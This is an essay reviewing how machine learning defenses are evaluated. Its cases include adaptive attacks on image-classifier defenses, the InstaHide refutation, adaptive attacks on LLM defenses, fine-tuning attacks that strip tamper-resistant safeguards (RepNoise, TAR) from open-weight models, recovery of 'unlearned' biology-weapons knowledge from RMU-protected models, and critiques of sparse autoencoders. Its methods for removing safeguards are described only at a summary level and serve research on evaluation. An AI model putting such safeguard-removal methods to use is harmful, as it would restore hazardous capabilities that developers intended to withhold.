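In NeurIPS's published reviews of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), all three reviewers accepted that the results were correct but disagreed about their value. Reviewer 2, who claimed a long publication record in security, found the paper important because it exposed the low quality of the defenses that conferences were accepting, and considered the failures a sufficient contribution. Reviewer 1 mainly valued the guidance on how to test a defense.

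Reviewer 3 praised the writing, the released code, the correspondence with the designers and the list of common attack themes, but named significance as the main problem. Carlini's papers of 2017 and 2018 had already shown that defenses tend to fail under stronger attacks than their designers had tried. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) had already given designers and reviewers advice on how to test defenses, and other researchers could help to improve the document. Reviewer 3 also objected that the technical part was not novel, because most of the attacks used known techniques.

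Tramèr and colleagues had said the same about their techniques, but they considered it a finding, because if existing tools can break a defense, its designers could have broken it before submitting. Reviewer 3 counted it against the attack paper. Any paper that uses an attack to show carelessness faces this difficulty, because a simpler attack is stronger evidence of carelessness but less impressive in itself.

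Reviewers 1 and 3 also asked about AutoAttack, a set of attacks that Croce and Hein had just presented at ICML and that needs no tuning to a particular defense. Reviewer 3 noticed that many of the thirteen defenses had been broken with better attack settings, which a program can find on its own, and asked how many had really required a custom attack. The question mattered because the paper's key message was that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The authors answered with a comparison, which satisfied Reviewer 1 that the custom attacks did better than AutoAttack in many cases. Reviewer 3 was also satisfied but wanted the discussion added to the paper.

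Both also disliked the format. Thirteen case studies don't fit into a conference paper, so most of the analysis went into the supplement, and Reviewer 1 found the attacks hard to understand without it. Reviewer 3 suggested dropping some of the defenses and analyzing a few in full. This would probably have made the paper better to read, but readers would then have had to trust that the authors had not kept only the cases that suited them.

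In the NeurIPS meta-review, the area chair described the first reviews as mixed, with concerns about how the authors chose the defenses and analyzed the findings. After the authors' reply and several rounds of discussion, the reviewers tended to agree that the paper "has its value although being not perfect", and the area chair recommended acceptance. This was a cooler reception than a similar paper had received two years earlier, when it won a best-paper award.

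The two papers faced different reviewers at different conferences, so the comparison proves little. But one difference fits with Reviewer 3's doubts. The 2018 paper traced seven failures to one cause and named it, while the 2020 paper reported that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. The 2020 finding may well be closer to the truth, but it gives readers less to take away, and its lesson about diligence was already familiar to researchers.

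### InstaHide, and why an attack needs a claim

Reviewer 2's one serious complaint was that Tramèr and colleagues did not specify what the attacker in each case knows and can do. The reviewer thought that calling an attack "white-box" was not enough, because security researchers use the term differently. The omission did limited harm for image classifiers, since the designers of the defenses had stated how large a change they allowed. It matters much more when designers leave their claims vague.

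*InstaHide* (Huang, Song, Li and Arora, ICML 2020) proposed a way for several parties to train a network together without exposing their private images. Each party blends every private image with several others, randomly flips the signs of the resulting pixel values, and trains an ordinary network on the scrambled images. InstaHide took second place in the Bell Labs Prize that year. Carlini objected publicly, arguing among other things that nobody could falsify InstaHide's claims.

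A claim of robustness is easy to falsify, because one altered image within the stated limit is enough. To make a privacy claim equally definite, its designers would have to state what a snooper can see, how much computing the snooper can use, and what counts as a leak. The snooper might see only the scrambled pictures, or the trained network as well. A snooper may want to recover a recognizable photograph or only to learn whether a certain patient's scan was in the collection, and a scheme can prevent one without preventing the other.

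If the designers leave these matters open, an attacker who recovers a blurred photograph cannot tell whether the scheme has failed. The designers can reply that they never promised to prevent that, much as the researchers behind local intrinsic dimensionality told Athalye and colleagues in 2018 that they had not proposed a defense. A reviewer of the attack then has to work out what the original paper meant before judging whether the attack refutes it.

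In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) therefore wrote the missing definitions themselves. They use "instance encoding" for any scheme that alters the training data and then trains a normal network on the result. They defined two ways to attack such a scheme, each with its own standard of privacy. They proved impossibility results for the more demanding standard and carried out practical attacks on InstaHide for the weaker one. Because the proofs concern the general approach, the paper is useful even to readers who have never heard of InstaHide.

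Their paper appeared in 2021 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, not at ICML. Someone who follows only the machine learning conferences could see InstaHide accepted and miss its refutation. However, Huang and colleagues cite the attack in the current version of their paper and thank Carlini, his team and Tramèr for suggesting attacks.

If a claim about a defense is precise, researchers can judge whether it is plausible before they attack the defense. One of the thirteen defenses of 2020 had a reported accuracy of over 75 percent on handwritten digits when an attacker could alter 55 pixels. Other researchers had already shown that altering 25 pixels can be enough to change the digit a person sees. Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that any defense could do so much better than the human eye. When they tested this one, a typical successful attack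 needed to alter 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a network with no defense.

### *Ensemble everything everywhere*: a break that broke its own rules

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) published *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defense for image classifiers, in August. They claimed robustness only against attackers who change each color value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, so an attack must stay within that limit to refute the claim. Without adversarial training, they reported about 72 percent accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. This matched the top three models on CIFAR-10 and beat the best specialized method on CIFAR-100 by about five points. Light adversarial training raised accuracy to about 78 and 51 percent, which beat the earlier records by five and nine points.

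The defense gives the network four copies of each image at once, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it slightly and changes its contrast and color a little. Fort and Lakshminarayanan based this on the small, constant movements of the human eye. They also collect predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers classifying it as a dog.

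They combine these answers with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one predictor. Suppose nine of ten predictors give the label "car" a score of 1 and an attacker has pushed the tenth to 50. The average is 5.9, so "car" may win, but the median is still 1, so the attacker gains nothing if the median is used. CrossMax first adjusts the scores so that no predictor or class can dominate, then takes the median or a fixed rank, such as the third-highest score.

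As further evidence, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that when they altered an image to fool their network, the changes often looked to a person like the attack's target class, while attacks on ordinary networks tend to produce changes that look like static. They proposed that networks with this property will usually also be robust. In a forum post, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision*, Fort presented the work as a small version of the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. A NeurIPS 2024 workshop on adversarial machine learning accepted the paper as a poster.

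On 22 November, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), a team that again included Carlini and Tramèr, posted *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, a short note arguing that the defense was not robust. In their view, the randomness and the unusual way of combining scores hid the gradient. When they adapted their attack to this, accuracy dropped to nearly zero.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, could not reproduce the attack with his own program, which tracked how far each image had moved from the original. He read the attackers' code and found that the attack ran in up to twenty rounds, each of which kept its changes within 8 steps, as it should. But each round measured those steps from where the previous round had stopped instead of from the original image.

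For example, an attacker may move a pixel with a brightness of 60 anywhere between 52 and 68. If round one moves it to 68, round two should still keep it at or below 68, but this program measured the limit from 68 and allowed 76. By round twenty the pixel could have reached 220. Fort ran the code and measured changes of about 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 steps after the first four rounds. One image he shows had changed by 83 steps, more than ten times the limit, and the damage is easy to see.

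Zhang agreed with Fort by email on 10 December, eighteen days after posting the note, and two days later Tramèr publicly called it an unfortunate mistake. The attackers then repeated their tests within the limit. In the corrected version, the defense's accuracy under attack falls from 48 percent to 14 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 62 percent to 11 percent on CIFAR-10.

The correction weakened the verdict but did not reverse it. The defense keeps 14 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, where random guessing among the hundred classes would score 1 percent, so it does resist some attacks. But Fort and Lakshminarayanan had claimed to beat the best specialized method on that dataset by about five points, which puts that method at about 43 percent. The corrected figure is far below that.

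Fort did not concede that much. He pointed out that Zhang and colleagues had attacked a demonstration version from a public notebook, and that he had a much stronger one built from all 54 layers of a large network. He attacked that version within the limit and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20 percent on CIFAR-100. The two figures concern different versions, so they can both be right. But an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Fort's figure comes from a first attempt by the defense's own designer. Even if it is accurate, it appears to be less than half of the original 48 percent.

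He also objected to the limit itself, because some of the altered images that fooled his network seemed to fool people too. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, he showed the audience an altered house that the network classified as a road and an altered sea that it classified as a mountain. When he asked them to choose from a short list of classes, they mostly chose the same ones as the network. If a change of 8 steps can alter what a person sees, then the benchmark counts some sensible answers as errors.

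The point is fair for tiny, blurry pictures, and it resembles the argument about 25 altered pixels in handwritten digits. But two images and a lecture audience are not enough to show how often people are fooled. To explain the fall from 48 percent to 14 percent, about a third of all the test images would have to fool people.

### What a reviewer can ask of an attack

The 2024 error shows that confirming an attack requires both running the classifier on the altered image and subtracting the original image from it to check that no value has moved more than the limit allows. The subtraction has to be done on the finished images, outside the attack program. A reviewer who read only the central attack routine in Zhang's code would have missed the error, because that routine enforced the limit correctly and the fault was in the loop that called it.

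Reviewers seldom have time to run code, but they can ask authors to report the largest change in the final images and to release those images with the code. Even a printed example would have helped in this case, because a picture changed by 83 brightness steps looks different from one changed by 8.

Reviewers should also ask whether the attackers tested the defense as its designers intended. Zhang and colleagues started from 62 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, ten points below the defense's headline figure. In the 2018 re-test of stochastic activation pruning, Carlini used a setting that weakened the defense. A sensible attacker first reproduces the designers' reported accuracy with their own attack and settings, and explains any gap before going further.

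The teams behind the two mistakes were among the most experienced in the field, so a strong reputation is a poor substitute for these checks. Somebody found each error by looking at the code. In 2024 that person had designed the defense and found the error in less than three weeks, while the 2018 error stood for more than two years. Designers have a stake in the result, as attackers do, but that gives them a strong motive to look closely. This is an argument for showing them an attack before publication, as Tramèr and colleagues did in 2020.

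The episode also bears on a question that Reviewers 1 and 3 asked Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, whether an automated attack would be enough. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack left Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defense with about 48 percent accuracy, while the corrected custom attack left it with 14 percent. A reviewer who relied on the AutoAttack score would have accepted the defense as a new record. Designers still cannot leave the testing of their defenses to a standard program, even though breaking defenses may have become familiar.

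### When the limit is a matter of opinion

Researchers have since shifted much of their attention from image classifiers to large language models, where the same pattern seems to hold. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported that most of a dozen published defenses for language models failed against adaptive attackers.

Reviewers will find such results harder to judge. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue that research on attacks and defenses was already slow on what they call toy problems, such as small changes to images, often because of careless evaluation. They think the move to language models has made things worse because the problems are now less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. The paper was first posted in 2025 and later published in a 2026 volume of the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. It is a position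 paper based on case studies and does not measure how often evaluations go wrong.

In the image cases, everyone agrees on the correct label, and a program can check whether an attack stays within the limit of 8 brightness steps. But a person trying to get a harmful answer from a language model may write any text, so no natural limit separates fair attacks from unfair ones. Researchers must also judge whether the answer is harmful, and they often leave that judgment to another language model. If attackers report that a defense fails 90 percent of the time and its designers report 10 percent, both groups may have counted correctly but disagreed about which attacks or answers to count.

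Fort could show that the attack on his defense had broken the rules because the rules were written down and consisted of one number. Defenses for language models usually have no such number, so if a designer suspected an attacker of breaking the rules, a reviewer would have to read the attacker's examples and decide whether each one is a real failure.

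## Safety methods that failed independent tests

An attack on a language model is easier to judge if the designers of its safeguard state in advance what an attacker may do. Two teams did this for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a network learns in training) anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off users, but it loses that control when it releases the weights. Anyone can then train the model further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. A little fine-tuning often removes ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

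Researchers call a safeguard durable if changing a model's weights does not remove it, or if removing it that way is much harder than usual. Policymakers are interested in such safeguards because they might let companies release weights with less risk of misuse.

### Two durable safeguards, attacked five times over

Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise, which scrambles a model's internal response to harmful questions. They reported that their model still refused over 90 percent of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) presented TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR suppresses a model's knowledge of a subject such as biological weapons, then trains the model to resist attempts to restore that knowledge. They tested it against 28 fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps and concluded that it was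 the first method to prove robust under such testing.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested both methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the two teams' released models and kept to the kinds of attack the teams had said they were defending against. At the TAR team's request, they mainly tested the newer of its two versions.

The RepNoise team ran its attacks with the training examples in a fixed order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, ran each attack five times and kept everything else the same. The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, but in two of the three settings, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one with no defense.

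Qi and colleagues tested TAR on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge with four options per question. Before any attack, a model protected by TAR scores about 25 percent, no better than guessing. TAR's designers had reported that two attacks left the score there and that a third raised it to about 45 percent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with the designers' own code. The most successful run of each raised the score above 60 percent, close to the unprotected model's score.

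Repetition matters because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If each attempt works with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that works 30 percent of the time has about an 83 percent chance of working at least once in five attempts. A designer who runs it once will probably see it fail and may honestly report that the safeguard held.

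The attacks also became more consistent when Qi and colleagues replaced the two teams' own training programs with a widely used one. They suspect that TAR worked partly by making fine-tuning numerically unstable, so that an attack could accidentally damage the model's abilities instead of restoring the knowledge. This resembles the obfuscated gradients of 2018, which disrupted the attacker's calculation without removing the weakness.

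Results for the first version of TAR also depended on how testers asked the questions. The standard test gives the model a bare question and checks which of the letters A to D it rates most likely as the next word. Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format, where it answered in sentences, and had either human readers or GPT-4o, another language model, identify the chosen option. Accuracy rose from about 25 percent to over 45 percent with no change to the weights.

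The second version fixed this problem but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. The protected model also did worse when tested on a wider range of tasks than the designers had tried, and it answered some harmful requests that the original model refused.

Both teams had described their methods as removing or unlearning harmful information. Qi and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the models on data without that information, which should not bring back anything the models had really lost. Both models largely recovered the abilities the safeguards were supposed to remove.

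### What a designer may claim

Qi and colleagues also criticized Tamirisa and colleagues for summarizing their results as an average over 28 attacks, because a real attacker will look for the best attack rather than pick one at random. If 27 attacks leave a model at 25 percent and one raises it to 60 percent, the average is only 26.25 percent, but the safeguard has still failed. Tamirisa and colleagues had found and reported an attack that largely broke TAR, but they did not emphasize it in their claims about security.

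Qi and colleagues point to the TL-15 rating for safes as a model for better claims. It certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to a buyer even though it doesn't guarantee that nobody can ever open the safe. Similarly, a safeguard that survives accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning would be worth having, provided its designers claimed only that.

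ICLR accepted both the TAR paper and the critique for its 2025 conference. The two decisions are compatible, because a method can be a useful first step even if its designers overstate its strength. Qi and colleagues credit both teams with early progress and say that their methods may still make attacks harder in some cases. In its paper, the TAR team thanks five of the ten critics for useful discussions. In the proceedings abstract, the team claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, a lower figure than 5,000.

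The abstract of *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* on ICLR's website cautions against "over-reliance" on such methods in their current state, while the published paper calls for "more careful characterization" of their limits. Unlike in 2018, the claim and the re-test both appear in the 2025 proceedings.

### Unlearning that left the knowledge in place

Safety training teaches a model to refuse hazardous questions, but users often find ways around the refusals. Unlearning is meant to remove the hazardous knowledge itself, so that users can't extract it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked whether unlearning removes this knowledge any better than safety training does.

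Łucki and colleagues mainly targeted RMU, an unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP test. RMU disrupts a model's internal signals when its input concerns a hazardous subject. Łucki and colleagues compared it with a second unlearning method, NPO, and with safety training using a common technique called DPO. They applied all three to the same model. Before they applied these methods, the model scored 64.4 percent on the biology questions and 58.1 percent on a test of general knowledge.

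| Protection | Biology score after protection | Highest score recovered without further training | Score after brief training on other material | General knowledge after protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 29.9% | 64.7% | 61.6% | 57.1% |
| NPO (unlearning) | 29.5% | 46.0% | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| DPO (safety training) | 27.9% | 50.7% | 57.0% | 49.7% |

The testers recovered the full original score from the model protected with RMU without further training, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. NPO resisted better but lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points. Further training on material outside the hazardous subject restored the full score under all three protections.

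RMU's designers were defending against an attacker who can only send questions to the model and read its answers. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that they had more access. They could inspect and alter the model's internals, and they also used the model from before unlearning or an equivalent. Their results therefore refute the claim that RMU removes hazardous knowledge, but not the claim that it hides such knowledge from ordinary users. They respond that unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge, and that anyone who downloads an open-weight model has access to its internals.

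Li and colleagues had already reported that fine-tuning on the hazardous subject would disable RMU, but such training might teach the model the subject again. Łucki and colleagues ruled out that explanation by fine-tuning on unrelated material or not training the model at all.

Their scores also probably overstate how useful the recovered knowledge would be to a criminal. RMU makes a model produce gibberish when it detects a hazardous subject, and in some tests the model chose the right multiple-choice answer but could not hold a conversation. One technique restored the ability to converse, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident.

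Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods do not differ from safety training, which is a stronger claim than some of their results support. When they read answers directly from the model's intermediate layers, accuracy was 48.2 percent with DPO, a safety training method, but only 31.8 percent with RMU, an unlearning method. Unlearning hid the knowledge from that test better than safety training did, although it did not remove it.

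The paper first appeared as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on attacking generative AI, and then in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), whose reviewers mainly judge whether a paper's evidence supports its claims. That standard suits this paper because most of its techniques are small changes to known ones. One NeurIPS reviewer had raised that objection to the 2020 paper that broke thirteen defenses.

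### Image protections and the artists who use them

Someone can fine-tune an image generator on an artist's pictures until it imitates the artist's style. To guard against this, artists can use tools such as Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth to make small changes to their pictures before putting them online. Like the changes in adversarial examples, these are hardly noticeable to people, but they are meant to mislead a model that trains on the pictures.

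In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested tools that alter artists' images to prevent AI models from imitating their style. The tools had been downloaded millions of times. The researchers found that an imitator could defeat the protection with little effort, using readily available image-processing tools.

No program can score whether an imitation of a style is good, so Hönig and colleagues ran a user study with the work of ten artists. They made imitations with one generator trained on unprotected pictures and another trained on protected pictures after an attempt to undo the protection. Five people judged each comparison between the two. They would prefer the imitations based on protected pictures about half the time if the protection had no lasting effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

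For all three tools, the strongest method of getting around the protection had a median success rate above 40 percent. Some trace of the protection usually remained, but not enough to spoil the imitation. Even when the imitator made no attempt to undo Glaze, the success rate was 30 percent, compared with at most 10 percent in its designers' evaluation. Artists declined to take part in the study, so the judges may have missed differences that a professional would see.

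Hönig and colleagues told the makers of the tools about their results before publishing them. The Glaze team posted a reply thanking them for rigorous testing and confirming that their method significantly weakened the first version of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0. The team objected, however, that the method replaces many of the original pixels with pixels predicted by a model, so the more protection it removes, the more of the artist's style it loses. They saw the most damage in faces, textured art and high-contrast art, and found flat, smooth styles easier to imitate.

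Part of that objection no longer holds. The Glaze team had tested its own version of the method, and later added an update saying that Hönig and colleagues had shared their code, which produced better images. Still, the effect varied considerably between styles and artists, and a median over ten artists can hide that variation.

The two teams also disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team read the paper as mainly arguing that nobody should release a protective tool that others may later break, and that imperfect protection is worse than none. They compared Glaze to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them. They released version 2.1 in response and said that artists would update the tool and treat their pictures again.

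The comparison with a virus scanner holds only in part. An updated scanner protects the same computer, but an imitator may already have saved a picture with the old protection, and the artist cannot update that copy. So a tool for pictures has to withstand future methods as well as present ones. It may still deter imitators who will not take the extra trouble, but a user study of determined imitators cannot measure how many it deters. The main danger for an artist who believes Glaze makes her work safe is that she will publish work she would otherwise have kept offline.

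Others have since reached similar results. *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness*, by Nasyrov, Bach and Laube, tested Glaze 2.1 with viewers who were not artists and found significant vulnerabilities. It examined image changes that social media platforms typically apply, such as compression and resizing. The University of Cambridge has announced that an international group found critical weaknesses in Glaze and a related tool, NightShade. Together, the two tools had almost nine million downloads.

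Before ICLR accepted the paper, it was a spotlight at a workshop on generative AI and law at ICML 2024.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Sparse autoencoders are a research tool that safety researchers hoped would let them see what a language model is thinking about. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites the list x as a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from f:

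f = ReLU(Wx + b)

rebuilt x = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, b, D and c are numbers that the SAE learns. In the basic design, training minimizes

(squared error of the rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second pushes entries of f toward zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers call the entries of f features and hope that each one corresponds to something a person can name, such as "text in French" or "a request to deceive someone".

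Researchers can judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how well it rebuilds the activations or by how sensible its features look, but neither shows that it helps with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help with probing, which means training a small classifier on a model's activations to detect something about the text, such as whether a statement is true. They compared probes that read SAE features with simple methods that read the activations directly, including the usual baseline, logistic regression, which learns one weight for each activation and adds up the weighted values.

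Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on over a hundred datasets, in conditions where readable features ought to help, such as few labeled examples, wrong labels, or test data that differ from the training data. On average, the SAE probes did worse than logistic regression in every condition. They sometimes did better on individual datasets, so the researchers also tested whether it would help to have both kinds of probe to choose from, and found that adding SAE probes brought no consistent improvement.

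SAEs at first looked useful for spotting misleading patterns and poor labels in datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simple methods. They wrote that they could not rule out other uses. In a forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they said it was reasonable to keep working on more ambitious versions of the idea, but that this was different from believing current SAEs are great.

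*AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues also presented at ICML 2025, tested another use of SAEs: steering, or changing a model's activations while it writes so that a chosen concept appears in the text. To steer with an SAE, researchers find the feature that seems to stand for the concept and strengthen it. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and asking the model in the prompt to include the concept worked best. Wu and colleagues also introduced a new method, which did well at both steering and detecting concepts.

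Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a similar conclusion in a test closer to practical safety work. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data, and found that SAEs did worse than simple probes. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the result in a March 2025 forum post, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, and said the team had decided to give SAEs less priority.

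The task may have been unfair to SAEs. A probe restricted to a few readable concepts will handle unfamiliar requests better only if those concepts are the ones that carry over, and there was no strong reason to expect this. The failure may therefore reflect a limit of readable concepts in general rather than a fault in SAEs. However, the team chose the task to find out whether SAEs were worth pursuing, and if nobody can find an advantage on practical tasks, there is little reason to keep investing in them.

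In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data built from features they had chosen, so that they could count how many each SAE found. According to ICML's listing of the paper, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although they accounted for around 71 percent of the variation in the data. This can happen because the same data can be rebuilt in many ways. For example, if two features usually occur together, an SAE can store them as one and rebuild the data almost perfectly without finding either.

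*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* narrowed its claim between versions. The February preprint stated that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the true features, while the ICML abstract limits the finding to three of the four designs. Tests on artificial data also cannot show how many features an SAE finds in a real language model, because nobody knows that model's true features.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call *Steering LLMs?* a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They argue that the benchmark underestimated SAEs because results depend heavily on which feature a researcher amplifies and how the researcher labels it. When they chose and labeled features with their own method, SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning.

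The rebuttal's method is supervised, meaning it uses labeled examples of the concepts. Much of the appeal of SAEs was that they would find concepts without labels. With labels available, a researcher could also use other methods, including LoRA. The rebuttal is therefore good evidence that SAE features can steer a model and that *AxBench* understated this, but it is weaker evidence for choosing an SAE over those other methods.

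### Did the extras help?

Each of these papers reported a failure and also contributed something else, such as a benchmark, a new method or advice on testing. If reviewers find it hard to reward a paper that only reports a failure, the papers that contributed more should have done better in review.

| Work | What came with the failure | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Advice on testing and reporting | ICLR 2025 |
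| Łucki and colleagues | Tests adapted to unlearning | NeurIPS 2024 workshop, then TMLR |
| Hönig and colleagues | User study and a stronger method of imitation | ICML 2024 workshop, then ICLR 2025 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Comparison across over a hundred datasets | ICML 2025 |
| *AxBench* | Benchmark and a new method | ICML 2025 |
| Smith and colleagues | Notes from several smaller experiments | Forum post |

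The table only weakly supports the idea. Every accepted paper offered something beyond a failure, but the six works include no rejected paper that reported only a failure, so there is nothing to compare them with. Acceptance also does not show which part of a paper persuaded the reviewers. Only *AxBench* introduced a new method that competed with the one it criticized, and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues was accepted without one.

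The papers on unlearning and on artists' tools make a closer comparison because Rando and Tramèr worked on both. Each paper presents attacks adapted to a particular kind of protection and concludes that the protection gives a false sense of security. The paper on artists' tools appeared at ICLR and the one on unlearning in TMLR. Extras do not explain the difference well, since both papers had them. One possible reason is that millions of people had downloaded the artists' tools, while RMU was known mainly to researchers. But the authors may also have simply chosen different venues.

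The probing paper and the DeepMind post are even more alike. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of DeepMind co-wrote the two works, which both found that SAEs did worse than simple probes. The probing paper was published at ICML. Reviewers did not reject the post; Smith and colleagues wrote that they did not consider their results "a good fit for turning into a paper". A reader who searched only the conference proceedings would have missed DeepMind's decision to invest less in SAEs.

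The Google DeepMind team had also published an earlier forum update, a mix of promising first steps, replications and negative results that did not yet meet its own bar for a paper. Conferences cannot make up for this by asking reviewers to be kinder to negative results, because many such results never reach a reviewer.

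## Critiques of popular techniques and beliefs that won awards

Critiques can also win a conference's highest honor. After the obfuscated gradients award in 2018, ICML gave a best-paper award in 2019 to a critique of disentangled representations, then a popular goal in image modeling. NeurIPS gave outstanding paper awards to critiques of reinforcement learning research in 2021 and of "emergent abilities" in language models in 2023. A NeurIPS runner-up in 2025 questioned whether reinforcement learning gives language models new reasoning ability. None of these last four papers relied on a gain over the state of the art.

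### Why images alone cannot reveal their causes

A photograph of a chair depends on a few facts, such as the chair's shape, its color and the camera angle, which researchers call factors of variation. A network that compresses images into short lists of numbers usually mixes these factors, so turning the camera changes many numbers at once. In a disentangled representation, a change in one factor changes only one number. Researchers hoped these representations would be easier to interpret and would let other programs learn new tasks from fewer examples.

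The leading methods tried to learn these lists without supervision, from images whose factors nobody had labeled. All were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Each added a penalty to training, usually to make the numbers statistically independent.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no such method can work for every kind of data. Two factors are enough to see why. Suppose that images depend only on an object's size, z₁, and its brightness, z₂, which vary independently, each following the standard bell curve. Now define two other numbers:

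u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

Suppose an image's size z₁ and brightness z₂ vary independently and each follows the standard bell curve. The same is then true of u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Size and brightness can be calculated from u₁ and u₂, so a program could produce the same images, with the same frequencies, from either pair. If size rises by 1 and brightness stays the same, u₁ and u₂ both rise by about 0.71. A network that outputs size and brightness is therefore disentangled if z₁ and z₂ are the true factors, and entangled if u₁ and u₂ are. The images are identical either way, so a method given only the images cannot be right in both cases.

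Bell curves make the example easy because rotating them leaves them unchanged, but the theorem applies to any two or more independent factors that vary continuously. It guarantees infinitely many alternative descriptions in which every new number depends on every old one.

Locatello and colleagues described the result as perhaps unsurprising and pointed to similar findings in research on causality and on separating mixed signals, some of them from 1999. They still considered disentanglement possible, because real images have structure and a method with suitable built-in preferences, known as inductive biases, might find the right factors. The theorem shows that success must come from such preferences, so researchers should state theirs.

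### Twelve thousand models and the role of luck

The theorem left open whether the assumptions built into existing methods happened to suit the images that researchers used. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained each of six methods at six penalty strengths on seven data sets. They repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting values and other chance elements of training. This produced 12,600 models, which would take one graphics processor about two and a half years to train and test.

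The data sets were simple, with images of toys, cars or basic shapes. In one, the team filled the background with patches of Munch's *The Scream*. All six methods used the same network design and training settings, and the team fixed the penalty strengths in advance. The team then scored the models on six published measures of disentanglement.

The scores of the different methods overlapped heavily. The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variation in scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41 percent. In many cases, a lucky run with a bad penalty strength beat an unlucky run with a good one.

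The choice of method still mattered. A share of 37 percent is considerable, and some methods reached higher top scores than others on particular data sets, though none did so consistently. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that a different range of penalty strengths might have helped some methods. But a researcher who trained a few networks and reported the best could easily have credited a new penalty with an advantage that came from the random seed.

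Choosing among trained models also proved harder than training them. The measures of disentanglement require the true factors, which users of an unsupervised method don't know. Locatello and colleagues therefore tried choosing settings on a data set where they knew the factors and reusing them elsewhere. When the measure and the data set stayed the same, their choice did at least as well as a randomly picked model 80.7 percent of the time. The figure fell to 59.3 percent on a different data set, and to 54.9 percent, little better than chance, when the measure changed too.

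The team also could not confirm the expected benefit that more disentangled representations reliably let a second program learn from fewer examples. They tested this by comparing the program's accuracy after 100 labeled examples with its accuracy after 10,000. They urged caution about this result because the models they tested were not reliably disentangled. They had also tested only one simple kind of task and had not examined other possible benefits, such as fairness or ease of interpretation.

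The team released the software and more than 10,000 of the trained models with the critique, so that other researchers could test new methods against them. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), added that the measures do not always agree on what counts as disentangled. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a short guide to the consequences for practitioners, the team advised researchers to make any supervision explicit, show a concrete benefit and test on several data sets. Researchers could follow this advice and still pursue disentanglement.

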